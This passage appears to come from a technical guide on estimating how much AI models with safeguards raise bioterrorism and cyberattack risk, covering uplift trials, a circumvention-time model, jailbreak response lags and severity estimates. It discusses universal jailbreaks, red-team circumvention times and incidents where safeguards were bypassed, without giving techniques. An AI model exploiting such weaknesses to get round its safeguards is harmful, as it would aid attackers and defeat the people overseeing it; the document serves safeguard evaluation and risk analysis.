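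Most participants were undergraduates, who worked four hours a day for hourly pay and could not ask anyone for help. An attacker may have accomplices, more time and a much stronger motive. But Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trial also tested the tasks separately, so it can't show whether anyone could carry out a whole project. A reviewer should therefore apply the trial's ratio only to the laboratory step and estimate the other steps separately.

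Attackers may also use models better than participants did. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who had the models' help, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. But in the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. More practice with models might therefore help attackers greatly on written tasks but much less in a laboratory.

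A company could measure remaining uplift directly by randomly assigning people to use the best alternative tools, the model without safeguards, or the model with safeguards. The last group would need access to skilled jailbreakers, or the trial would test only how the safeguards affect attackers who barely try to get past them. Such a trial is realistic for written tasks, where a few dozen participants are enough to detect a large effect.

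A laboratory trial of the model with its safeguards in place would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in success from 5 to 7 per cent. Active Site's trial had 153 people in total. For laboratory work, it is more practical to measure the uplift of the unguarded model and then estimate how much of it attackers would still get, given the time they need to get past the safeguards.

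## Converting circumvention time into remaining risk

Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model" for this last step, in which safeguards slow attackers down. An attacker with the guarded model can get the same help as one with the unguarded model, but it takes longer, so the attacker is more likely to give up before succeeding. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the purpose is to let a company set a threshold for measured safeguard performance and base its release decision on it.

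### The inputs and the equations

The model has seven inputs. The last column gives the values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who or what supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Threat experts | 5 |
| *D* | Average damage per success | Threat experts | 10,000 deaths |
| *T* | Time an attacker invests in an attempt | Threat experts | 30 days (60% of attempts), 90 days (30%), 180 days (10%) |
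| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after *t* days without the model | Threat experts | 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same with the unguarded model | Threat experts, using tests of the model's capabilities | 1%, 4%, 10% |
| *Q* | Requests per day to the unguarded model | Threat experts, using the same tests | 1 |
| *E*(*r*) | Total circumvention time for *r* requests | Red team | 2 days per request |

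The labels "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also use *T* for the risk threshold, but here it means only the time invested.

The yearly risk without the model is

*R*ₙₒₙₑ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *f*(*t*) describes how common each length of attempt is. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts, long and short. The risk with the guarded model, *R*ₚₒₛₜ, has the same form with *p*ₚₒₛₜ in place of *p*ₙₒₙₑ, and the remaining uplift is *R*ₚₒₛₜ − *R*ₙₒₙₑ.

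The second equation in the paper has a misprint. It calculates the risk without the model using the unguarded curve, *p*ₚᵣₑ, but according to the definitions, it should use *p*ₙₒₙₑ. With the misprint, the example below would show the guarded model saving 1,065 lives a year.

Nobody measures *p*ₚₒₛₜ directly. The model derives it from the unguarded curve with this rule:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

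An attacker who sends *r* requests to the unguarded model takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards on, an attacker takes *r*/*Q* days plus the circumvention time *E*(*r*) to send the same requests. Under the rule, both attackers have the same chance of success because they have received the same help, but the one facing safeguards reaches that chance later.

### A worked example

In the example, each request to the guarded model takes one day of ordinary work and two days of circumvention, three times as long as a request to the unguarded model. After 90 days, an attacker with the guarded model has made 30 requests and is as far along as an attacker with the unguarded model would be after 30 days.

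To apply the rule, the reviewer needs the unguarded curve at shorter times too. Suppose it passes through 0.05 per cent at 5 days, 0.2 at 10, 1 at 30, 2.5 at 60, 4 at 90 and 10 at 180, with straight lines between those points.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | No model | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% (unguarded at 10 days) |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% (unguarded at 30 days) |
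| 180 days | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.5% (unguarded at 60 days) |
| Average success | | 0.41% | 2.8% | 0.67% |
| Deaths per year | | 205 | 1,400 | 335 |
| Uplift, deaths per year | | | 1,195 | 130 |

Expected deaths per year are the average probability of success multiplied by 5 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per successful attempt. The safeguards cut the uplift from 1,195 deaths a year to 130, a reduction of 89 per cent, even though a determined attacker can always get past them.

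A company can also start from the risk it would accept and calculate how long circumvention must take. If it would accept no more than 100 added deaths a year, circumvention must take about two and a quarter days per request. Unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimize", this gives the red team a target to test against.

### Why the rule needs a floor

Suppose the company improves its safeguards until each request takes five days to get through, six times as long as before. The rule then gives success rates of 0.05, 0.4 and 1 per cent for the three lengths of attempt. The average is 0.25 per cent, which is below the attackers' 0.41 per cent success rate without the model, so the release would appear to save 80 lives a year.

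The mistake is that the rule makes every attacker go on using the model, however slow it becomes. Real attackers can ignore it and use whatever else they have. The reviewer should therefore replace the guarded chance of success with the no-model chance wherever the rule gives a lower figure:

guarded chance at time *t* = the larger of *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) and *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*).

The uplift is then zero. Clymer and colleagues' equations have no such floor. Some attackers would probably waste weeks on jailbreaks and end up worse off than if the model had never existed, but a company should not count that as a reduction in risk without evidence.

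The floor rises as other tools improve. Anthropic uses a draft scale to rate jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards. On that scale, a jailbreak that got a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have counted as severe in December 2021, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Averages hide the fastest attackers

The example gives every attacker the same circumvention time. If half of them instead needed half a day per request and the other half needed three and a half days, the mean would still be two days. But the first group would take 1.5 times as long as with the unguarded model, and the second group 4.5 times as long.

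| Circumvention time per request | 30-day attempt | 90-day attempt | 180-day attempt | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 0.6% (unguarded at 20 days) | 2.5% (at 60 days) | 6% (at 120 days) | 1.71% |
| 3.5 days | 0.1% (at 6.7 days) | 0.6% (at 20 days) | 2% (floor; the rule gives 1.5% at 40 days) | 0.44% |
| Both groups together | | | | 1.08% |
| 2 days for everyone | 0.2% | 1% | 2.5% | 0.67% |

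The uplift is about 330 deaths a year instead of 130. Fast attackers gain much more than slow ones lose, since slow ones can't do worse than the baseline. The bias could reverse if the unguarded curve levelled off after a few weeks, because extra speed would then help attackers little.

Clymer and colleagues define *E*(*r*) as a random variable with its own distribution, but that distribution never appears in their equations. A reviewer should apply the rule to each red teamer's results separately, then average the resulting chances of success. For red teamers who never get through the safeguards, the reviewer should use the chance of success without the model.

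Differences between people can be much larger than in this example. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic gives the times for the four people who answered all eight questions in its public test. They took an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The other 335 participants did not finish.

The shape of *E*(*r*) matters as much as its size. In the running example, an attacker spends 20 days getting past safeguards in a 30-day attempt and 120 days in a 180-day attempt. If a universal jailbreak instead takes 20 days once and no time afterwards, the 30-day attacker is no better off, but attackers making longer attempts lose only 20 days each. Their chances of success rise to 3 and 8.7 per cent, and the total uplift is about 740 deaths a year.

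Twenty days may be an overestimate. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI's experts took hours to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend the method to long tasks. A novice would take longer, unless someone shared the method.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This takes some work, because most of the assumptions can also be wrong in ways that understate the risk.

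1. **Nobody succeeds in under two weeks.** Shorter efforts don't count as attempts. If some of them succeed, the estimate is too low, and a model that speeds up the work makes this more likely.
2. **The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they start evenly through the year.** The estimate is too low if the release attracts new attackers and too high if the safeguards put people off. To be cautious, the reviewer can use a higher number for the guarded world alone. Seven attempts with the model and five without it would double the uplift to 264 deaths a year.
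3. **Attempts are independent.** If attackers share jailbreaks or learn from one another, later attempts succeed more often and the estimate is too low. It is too high if the first attack leads governments to tighten security.
4. **The model affects risk only by changing how much time success takes.** The estimate is too low if the model also makes attacks deadlier, or encourages people to persist for longer. It is too high if the company's monitoring leads to arrests, because the uplift model counts a ban only as lost time.
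5. **Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.** Attackers who take the most heavily guarded questions to another tool do better than the rule predicts, so the estimate is too low. It is too high if some are afraid to ask those questions at all.
6. **Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more.** If extra requests would help, for example by letting an attacker check each answer several times, the estimate is too low.

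The cyber models by Murray and colleagues avoid the fourth assumption by letting AI change every factor. A reviewer can combine the two approaches by using the time-based rule for the chance of success and estimating *a* and *D* separately for each world.

The sixth is easy to get wrong, because the reviewer should use a high number of requests in the red-team test and a low one in the conversion rule. In a footnote, Clymer and colleagues advise setting the number at an upper bound to stay conservative. This is right for the test, where a higher limit lets testers get more answers before the developer fixes a vulnerability. In the conversion rule, however, a higher number lowers the estimated risk, because attackers who need more requests for each day's progress are held up by the safeguards more often. If attackers in the example needed an answer only every second day, everything would take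 twice as long instead of three times, and the uplift would be about 380 deaths a year.

The rule also assumes that an answer obtained through a jailbreak is as good as one from the unguarded model, which usually overstates the risk. In Anthropic's public test, graders counted the useful details in each answer. Jailbroken answers that passed had fewer useful details than unguarded answers on seven of the eight questions, and about 30 per cent fewer overall. Part of this gap comes from how the test was run, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. A company that wants credit for degraded answers should measure how much they slow attackers, because a missing detail could delay an attack by an hour or ruin it entirely.

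### When a universal jailbreak appears

The calculation so far describes a steady state, in which the safeguards stay about as strong as they were in the test. Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to ask what happens if they suddenly fail:

1. Attempts begin at random times during the deployment, and each attacker's chance of success grows along the guarded curve.
2. On a chosen day, someone releases a universal jailbreak that nobody can fix.
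3. From then on, each attacker progresses at the unguarded speed, starting from the chance of success already reached.
4. The computer repeats this many times and averages the yearly rate of harm on each day.

In the running example, suppose the jailbreak appears when an attacker is 60 days into a 90-day attempt. Those 60 days are equivalent to 20 days with the unguarded model, which give a 0.6 per cent chance of success. The remaining 30 days each count as a full day with the unguarded model, so the whole attempt is equivalent to 50 days and has a 2 per cent chance of success. The chance would have been 1 per cent without the jailbreak, and 4 per cent if the model had been unguarded from the start.

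The harm therefore rises gradually, as attackers who have had the jailbreak longer complete their attempts. The table gives the chance of success for attempts ending on each day.

| Days since the jailbreak | 30-day attempts | 90-day attempts | 180-day attempts | Uplift, deaths per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1% | 2.5% | 130 |
| 30 | 1% | 2% | 3.5% | 570 |
| 90 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 995 |
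| 180 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 1,195 |

In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so their hypothetical developer's promise to respond within one month leaves time to spare. But the three months depend on the parameters they chose. In the table, a company with a threshold of 1,000 added deaths a year would also have about three months, while one with a threshold of 500 would have less than four weeks. Each company has to run the simulation with its own numbers before it promises a response time.

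Fixing a jailbreak doesn't immediately return the risk to its old level, because attackers keep the progress they have made. If the company in the example fixed the jailbreak after 30 days, the risk from uplift a month later would still be about 330 deaths a year.

The simulation makes three further assumptions. The first is that once the safeguards fail, the model behaves like the version without safeguards. This probably overstates the risk, since jailbreaks tend to degrade answers. The second is that an attacker's further progress depends only on the model and on the current chance of success. This may understate the risk, because someone who has worked for 60 days may have equipment and a list of unanswered questions, and could advance faster than someone who reached the same chance in 20 days. The third is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts begin or when they begin.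 This understates the risk if news of the jailbreak leads more people to try.

The paper's pseudo-code also overstates the risk, because it mistakenly adds the chance of success from before the jailbreak to a figure that already includes it. For the attacker above, it would give 2.6 per cent instead of 2. If the published simulation has the same error, the true lag is longer than three months.

### Can a company keep a one-month promise?

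The company has to both notice the problem and respond to it within the lag. Its one-month promise covers only the response, so with a three-month lag, the company has two months to find out that a jailbreak exists.

The developer may not learn of a jailbreak that quickly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The developer's own continuous red teaming is supposed to cover this gap, but that works only if it finds the jailbreak about as soon as attackers do.

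The response itself can be fast. Anthropic estimated in its May 2025 report that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks, which cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could take days. But the company expected to need weeks to months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness. In those cases, a developer can keep a one-month promise only by restricting access to the model.

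Anthropic had to cut off access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's cyber safeguards, and the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model three days after its release. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests.

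The suspension and repair together took less than three weeks, so one month is feasible. But the episode exposes a weakness in the promise, which applies only once the developer's own evaluation predicts too much risk. According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic neither fixed the jailbreak immediately nor disabled access. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could also do everything the technique revealed. A reviewer should ask who decides when the month begins. Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

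Anthropic's earlier safety argument, in its May 2025 report, used availability instead of lag. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It assumed that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so these jailbreaks would help only intermittently. That would remove most of the benefit for an attacker who needs each answer before knowing what to ask next, but very little for one who can save up five days of questions for the one day a jailbreak works.

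### Harms that need few requests

The safeguards in the running example reduce risk because circumvention time accumulates over many requests. Suppose an attacker needs only three answers, all at the start. The safeguards delay each answer by two days, so the attacker loses six days in total, whether the attempt lasts 30 days or 180. The average chance of success falls only from 2.8 to 2.5 per cent, and about 1,060 of the 1,195 added deaths a year remain. To prevent as many deaths as in the original example, the safeguards would have to delay each answer by weeks.

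Patching doesn't help much either. An attacker who needs three answers can use a jailbreak that works on only those three questions, and may have all the answers before the next daily update. If the attack also takes only days, the lag in the simulation disappears, and the uplift model may miss the attack because it only counts attempts that last at least two weeks.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for such harms, and Anthropic concedes that it has less assurance if attackers need only a short period of help. More harms may fall into this group as models improve, because a model that can carry out a long task by itself needs one request instead of dozens. Before using the uplift model, a reviewer should therefore ask threat experts for the smallest number of answers that would substantially help an attacker. If only a handful are enough, the company needs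 to stop nearly every harmful request or limit who can use the model.

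## Estimating the severity of harm

The calculations so far use a single figure for the damage from each successful attempt, such as 10,000 deaths in the last example. That figure is an average over outcomes that could differ a thousandfold. Experts should therefore estimate severity, the amount of harm a successful attempt causes, as a distribution that shows how likely each amount is.

### Stating which harm to count

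The severity estimate has to define "success" the same way as the rest of the chain. The severity parameter in Righetti's bioterrorism model covers only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, and only about one release in five causes such an epidemic. A reviewer who multiplied this parameter by the number of releases would overstate the deaths about fivefold.

The question should also say whether to count reported or excess deaths, and over what period. Two of the historical studies that Righetti used measure deaths per year, so Righetti doubled their figures on the assumption that an epidemic lasts two years. One of these studies records 2.5 million deaths from COVID-19, the number reported in the pandemic's first 72 weeks, whereas Righetti puts excess deaths over three years at 20 million.

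### Why a typical figure misleads

Most experts will picture a typical case when asked how many people an attack would kill. A typical case is close to the median, the death toll that half of all cases exceed. Expected harm depends on the mean, which can be much higher than the median if there is a small chance of outcomes far worse than usual (a long tail).

Analysts often describe such harms with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the harm follows a bell curve. An outcome ten times the median is then as likely as one a tenth of it. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the harm,

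mean = median × exp(σ²/2).

Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that an epidemic would kill between 0.1 and 10 million people. The median is the geometric midpoint, √(0.1 × 10) = 1 million. A 90 per cent range spans 3.29 standard deviations, so σ = ln(10 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 3.29 = 1.40. The mean is 1 million × exp(0.98), or about 2.7 million.

About three-quarters of such epidemics would kill fewer people than the mean. The worst 5 per cent, which would each kill more than 10 million people, account for 40 per cent of the expected deaths. A reviewer who used the median instead of the mean in the four-factor equation would understate the risk by a factor of 2.7.

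The mean also rises with the expert's uncertainty. If the range ran from 33,000 to 30 million, the median would still be 1 million, but the mean would be about 8.5 million. Experts who give ranges that are too narrow will therefore understate expected harm even if their medians are right.

Righetti's instructions to reviewers include an example of how much the choice of curve matters. In the example, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 per cent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of killing 10 million. Righetti gives the average as 1.4 million, but these figures give an average of 1.05 million.

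| Description of the harm | Average deaths |
|---|---|
| The true chances | 1.05 million |
| Lognormal, 0.1 to 1 million | 0.4 million |
| Lognormal, 0.1 to 10 million | 2.7 million |
| The same, with nothing above 10 million | 1.7 million |
| Worst case only: 10% chance of 10 million | 1 million |

The crudest description gives the closest estimate of expected harm because the worst case accounts for nearly all of it. Whatever curve a reviewer fits, it is worth asking each expert separately for the worst outcome they consider realistic and how likely it is.

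### How Righetti reached 2.5 million

No one has yet caused an epidemic through terrorism, so Righetti used natural epidemics as a guide. Marani and colleagues studied epidemics since 1600, and Glennerster and colleagues adjusted that work, for example by using only modern data. Fan and colleagues estimated about 20 million deaths per event from the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, far more than the others. Without that source, most of the averages Righetti compared, including those from a survey of forecasters, fell between 1 and 4.5 million deaths.

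Much of that average came from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. When Righetti left those out, the range fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. A reviewer's decision to include such unlikely events can therefore change the estimate more than their choice of historical study.

Righetti settled on 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 0.1 to 10 million. This estimate falls within the range of averages for the full record but assumes a thinner tail. In a lognormal distribution with that range, events above 100 million deaths contribute only about 3 per cent of the mean. Forecasters in the survey gave some support for a thinner tail, since they thought people were far less likely to cause such an event than the historical record implies. An attacker might also choose a virus that is easy to make over one that is deadly. But someone who wants to kill will avoid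 the mildest viruses, which cause some natural epidemics.

Righetti's yearly totals appear to mix up the mean and the median. The report calls 2,000 deaths a year today and 14,000 in the AI scenario "expected" deaths, but its summary chart marks the central estimates as 50th percentiles. Multiplying today's 0.15 per cent yearly chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, not 2,000.

The published ranges are 146 to 35,000 deaths today and 1,200 to 305,000 in the AI scenario. If both distributions are roughly lognormal, their means are roughly four times their medians, or about 8,000 and 58,000. The AI scenario would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of the published 12,000. A company that compared the published figure with a threshold for expected deaths could approve a release it should have rejected.

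### Converting deaths into money

To compare deaths with financial losses, Righetti uses the value of a statistical life, which is what a society will pay to prevent one death by slightly reducing a risk to many people. US government guidance, adjusted for inflation, gives a value of about $8.75 million. At that rate, 12,000 deaths a year come to $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion.

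The rate is a value judgment, and Righetti lists alternatives of $3 million and $1.3 million that give less weight to what rich countries can afford. Using them would reduce the total to $36 billion or $16 billion without changing any forecast.

The $105 billion also leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage. Righetti estimates lost output at $0.57 million per death, which would add only about $7 billion. But output doesn't fall in strict proportion to deaths. In a World Bank estimate that Righetti cites, a severe pandemic costs 3 per cent of world output, and two-thirds of that comes from people's efforts to avoid infection. An attack that killed few people but frightened many could be very expensive, and a fixed sum per death would miss most of the cost.

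Reviewers should report deaths alongside any money figure, as Righetti does. Reporting both makes mistakes easier to find. For example, one passage in Righetti's appendix values 2.5 million deaths at $9 trillion, but at $8.75 million per death the total is about $22 trillion.

### Long tails in cybercrime

SaferAI measures cyber harm directly in US dollars, so it needs no conversion, though a dollar total would leave out any patients who died because an attack disabled a hospital. The long tail still makes the average harm hard to estimate. In the data-theft example, the average theft with the guarded model cost $2 million. That could be the average if 99 of every 100 thefts cost $1 million each and the other cost $101 million. Experts who pictured only ordinary thefts would answer $1 million and halve the estimated risk.

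Murray and colleagues warn that their method has this weakness, because the experts' low, high and best estimates describe only the average loss. They then fit a curve with a fixed upper limit to these estimates, which prevents impossible values but rules out any average above that limit. They expect the method to understate total risk when tails are fat, and recommend modelling tail risks separately.

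A reviewer could split the data thefts into two scenarios, ordinary and disastrous. With 20 successful thefts a year, the ordinary ones cost about $20 million a year. A disastrous one happens about once every five years and also adds an average of $20 million a year. The total is still $40 million, but the board can now see that half of it comes from an event that will not occur in most years.

### Severity depends on who gets through

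Righetti uses one severity estimate for every attacker and suggests that future work should vary it by attacker. Several of the report's reviewers would have varied it. One reviewer expected biologists with doctorates to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates.

This could reverse an earlier conclusion. With equal severity, safeguards that stop only less trained attackers remove most of the risk that AI adds. Suppose instead that an epidemic caused by a laboratory-biology PhD kills 2.5 million people on average, and one caused by anyone else kills 25,000. Righetti's rounded release rates then give these added deaths per year:

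| Attackers | Equal severity | PhDs 100 times deadlier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory-biology PhDs | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 21,000 | 200 |
| Share prevented by stopping everyone else's uplift | 87% | 6% |

In the second case, the company would need safeguards that hold up against trained biologists, who are also the hardest users to tell apart from legitimate researchers.

The same example shows why a reviewer should ask about severity separately for the guarded and unguarded models. If safeguards returned the less trained attackers to their present success rate, total deaths would fall slightly. But the average number of deaths per epidemic would rise from about 560,000 to 2.1 million, because a larger share of the remaining attacks would come from experts.

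A model can also raise severity by helping attackers find something worse to use. In a second scenario, Righetti assumes that AI or other technology also helps people discover new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent, but the average severity rises from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths. The central estimate of yearly deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000. A review that measured only attackers' chance of success would miss most of that increase.

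### Measures outside the model

Severity also depends on how well the rest of society can respond. Early detection of an outbreak and fast vaccine production can limit an epidemic, and tested backups can limit the damage from a cyberattack. In the previous section's example, the guarded model added 130 deaths a year. If better public health measures halved the deaths per success, the model would add 65, even though attackers could get past its safeguards as easily as before. Such measures also reduce the harm from attackers who use other models, which the company's safeguards cannot do.

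Some measures mainly affect the tail. In the lognormal example, if vaccines capped deaths at 10 million per epidemic, the median would stay at 1 million, but the mean would fall from 2.7 to 2.1 million. A reviewer who asked only about the typical case would miss this benefit.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accounts for society's response in its criteria for which risks to track. A severe harm qualifies only if it would be felt immediately or is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The framework's guidelines also include contributing to pandemic preparedness and to cyberdefence tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) proposes giving defenders advanced AI and lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among the long-standing problems to fix.

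Some of these measures lower the chance of success instead of the severity. Fixing a software flaw makes a break-in less likely, for example, while a backup limits the damage after one. The reviewer should decide which factor each measure affects, to avoid counting it twice, and give credit only for measures that will be in place while the model is available. One of Righetti's reviewers argued that knowing a virus's genetic sequence from the start could speed up vaccine development. That lowers severity only if someone can manufacture and distribute the vaccine in time.

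### Expected harm or the chance of a catastrophe

A reviewer can avoid estimating the whole distribution by asking for the chance that harm exceeds a fixed level. Experts then forecast a yes-or-no outcome, which is easier to score later, and they don't have to decide whether the worst case is 50 million deaths or 500 million. US aviation regulators use a limit of this kind. Murray and colleagues recount that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours.

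That works well for aircraft because the number of people on board largely limits the deaths, but epidemics have no comparable limit. The two lognormal distributions above, with means of 2.7 and 8.5 million, both give a 50 per cent chance of more than 1 million deaths, so asking about that level would not distinguish them. Asking about a fixed level also leaves out everything below it, including many small attacks that together do great damage.

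Expected harm counts every outcome, and a reviewer can add it up across scenarios and compare it with a model's benefits. But the total may depend mostly on the part of the distribution that experts know least about.

A question about "severe harm" should also define the term with a number, because definitions differ widely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the level at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company still used it to classify its Astra model in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, sets a much lower level of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses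 from a single incident.

These definitions describe the size of a harm, not its expected value. The AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition because every epidemic in the model kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti instead concludes that it qualifies because its added risk is worth about $100 billion a year, but that sum is an average over many years and consists of the value placed on lives, not economic damage.

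Murray and colleagues mention both the probability that yearly damage exceeds some amount and 90 per cent confidence that *expected* yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. These two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. If everyone agrees that there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, everyone can be certain that the expected toll exceeds 5,000 deaths a year. Yet the chance that more than 5,000 people die in any given year is only 1 per cent. SaferAI's simulations vary the averages and not the outcomes of individual attacks, so they support claims about expected damage but not about the chance of a disastrous year.

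Asking experts for the chance of exceeding several levels of harm gives the reviewer both kinds of answer. Suppose an expert says that, of epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, 60 per cent would kill more than 100,000, 25 per cent more than 1 million, 6 per cent more than 10 million and 0.5 per cent more than 100 million. The reviewer subtracts each figure from the one before to get the chance of each band, then multiplies that chance by a representative number of deaths for the band.

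| Deaths | Chance | Representative figure | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 40% | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 35% | 300,000 | 105,000 |
| 1 to 10 million | 19% | 3 million | 570,000 |
| 10 to 100 million | 5.5% | 30 million | 1,650,000 |
| Over 100 million | 0.5% | 200 million | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 100% | | About 3.3 million |

The last band has a one in 200 chance but accounts for 30 per cent of the mean, and its representative figure of 200 million deaths is little more than a guess. Raising that figure to 500 million would increase the mean to 4.8 million but leave the chance of exceeding 10 million deaths at 6 per cent.

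## Combining the estimates and locating disagreement

The worked examples used one figure for each factor, but experts give ranges. A reviewer who keeps only the best guesses loses information about how wrong the total could be. Analysts usually combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for each factor from its range.

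### Running the simulation

1. Fit a curve to each expert's answer on each factor, showing how likely the expert thinks each value is.
2. Draw one value at random from each curve.
3. Calculate the yearly harm twice from those values, for the baseline and for the guarded model, and subtract. Any factor that the model doesn't affect must have the same value in both calculations.
4. Repeat many times. Righetti used 100,000 runs.
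5. Average the results to get the expected uplift, and count how many exceed the limit to get the chance that the uplift is too high.

For probabilities, Murray and colleagues fit beta distributions, which cannot go above 100 per cent. For counts and damages they use a related curve called PERT, which runs from a lowest value *a* through a most likely value *m* to a highest value *b*, and has a mean of

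(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) ÷ 6.

If an expert's curve for attempts per year runs from 2 to 20 and peaks at 5, the mean is 7. People asked for a best guess tend to give the peak, so this expert would probably answer 5, which is too low for calculating expected harm. In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues call it "statistically unsound" to combine such best guesses directly.

Most current models of AI risk sample each factor independently. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say that assuming independence is rarely justified.

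### Medians and means

Multiplying medians is a similar mistake. Suppose a total is the product of three independent, lognormally distributed factors, and the expert is 90 per cent sure that each lies within a factor of ten of its median. As in the epidemic example, each mean is then about 2.66 times its median, so the mean of the product is 2.66³, or about 19, times the product of the medians. If the medians multiply to 10 deaths a year, the expected number is about 190.

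The product of the medians is still the median of the total, so half of the draws fall below 10 deaths. About 11 per cent of the draws exceed the mean, but they account for 89 per cent of its value.

When the factors are independent and the model only multiplies them, a reviewer can get the expected harm by multiplying their means. The reviewer needs the simulation to find the chance of exceeding a limit, and to handle models that do more than multiply, such as one with the conversion rule that keeps an attacker's chance of success at or above the baseline.

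The simulation can also estimate the mean poorly if it uses too few draws. With the three factors above, the standard error of the mean is about 60 per cent after 1,000 draws and 6 per cent after 100,000. If rerunning the simulation with new random numbers noticeably changes the mean, it needs more draws.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

A reviewer with answers from several experts could average the answers for each factor and then multiply the averages, or multiply each expert's answers and then average the products. The two methods can give very different results.

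| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Expert B | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Average of the two totals | | | 0.75 |
| Product of the averaged inputs | 50.5 | 25.5% | 12.9 |

Both experts expect at most one success a year, but averaging their estimates of attempts and success rates before multiplying gives nearly 13. This method combines A's many attempts with B's high success rate, although neither expert believes in both. A probably counts every half-hearted effort as an attempt, while B counts only serious ones.

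Averaging the inputs first can also make the result too low. If one expert had said 100 attempts at 50 per cent and the other 1 attempt at 1 per cent, their totals would be 50 and 0.01, with an average of 25. The averaged inputs would be the same as before, so they would again give 12.9.

Geometric means avoid the problem because they give the same result in either order (0.71 successes a year for A and B). But a single answer of zero makes the result zero. A geometric mean also describes a typical opinion, so it can be far below the expected harm.

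For each draw, SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and takes all the factor estimates from that person. The final distribution is therefore a mixture of the experts' separate views of the total. Carrying whole distributions through the calculation has some experimental support. Hora, Dodd and Hora found that distributions built from components were better calibrated, though Henrion's team found no such gain.

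A few experts can dominate a mixture. If eight experts expect 100 deaths a year and a ninth expects 10,000, the average is 1,200, a figure none of them would defend. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the mean of the human experts' combined distribution exceeded at least three-quarters of the draws. A review should therefore publish each expert's total next to the combined one.

### Checking the total against judgment

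Experts may disagree with the total that their own answers imply. Righetti tested this with 11 reviewers of the bioterrorism model, six subject experts and five superforecasters, who each had about five hours for the task:

1. Before reading the evidence on each parameter, they gave quick estimates of how many people could make a virus and how likely an attack was.
2. They gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every parameter, separately for each type of attacker and each scenario.
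3. An interactive version of the model showed them the totals that their answers implied.
4. They gave a final "all things considered" estimate of each total, which could differ from the model's.
5. They read a summary of everyone's results and reasons, and could revise their answers. Righetti also alerted people whose answers contained clear errors or inconsistencies.

Several reviewers somewhat adjusted the totals their parameters implied. Righetti charts these changes but doesn't give their average size, and concludes that overall the model was "a good approximation".

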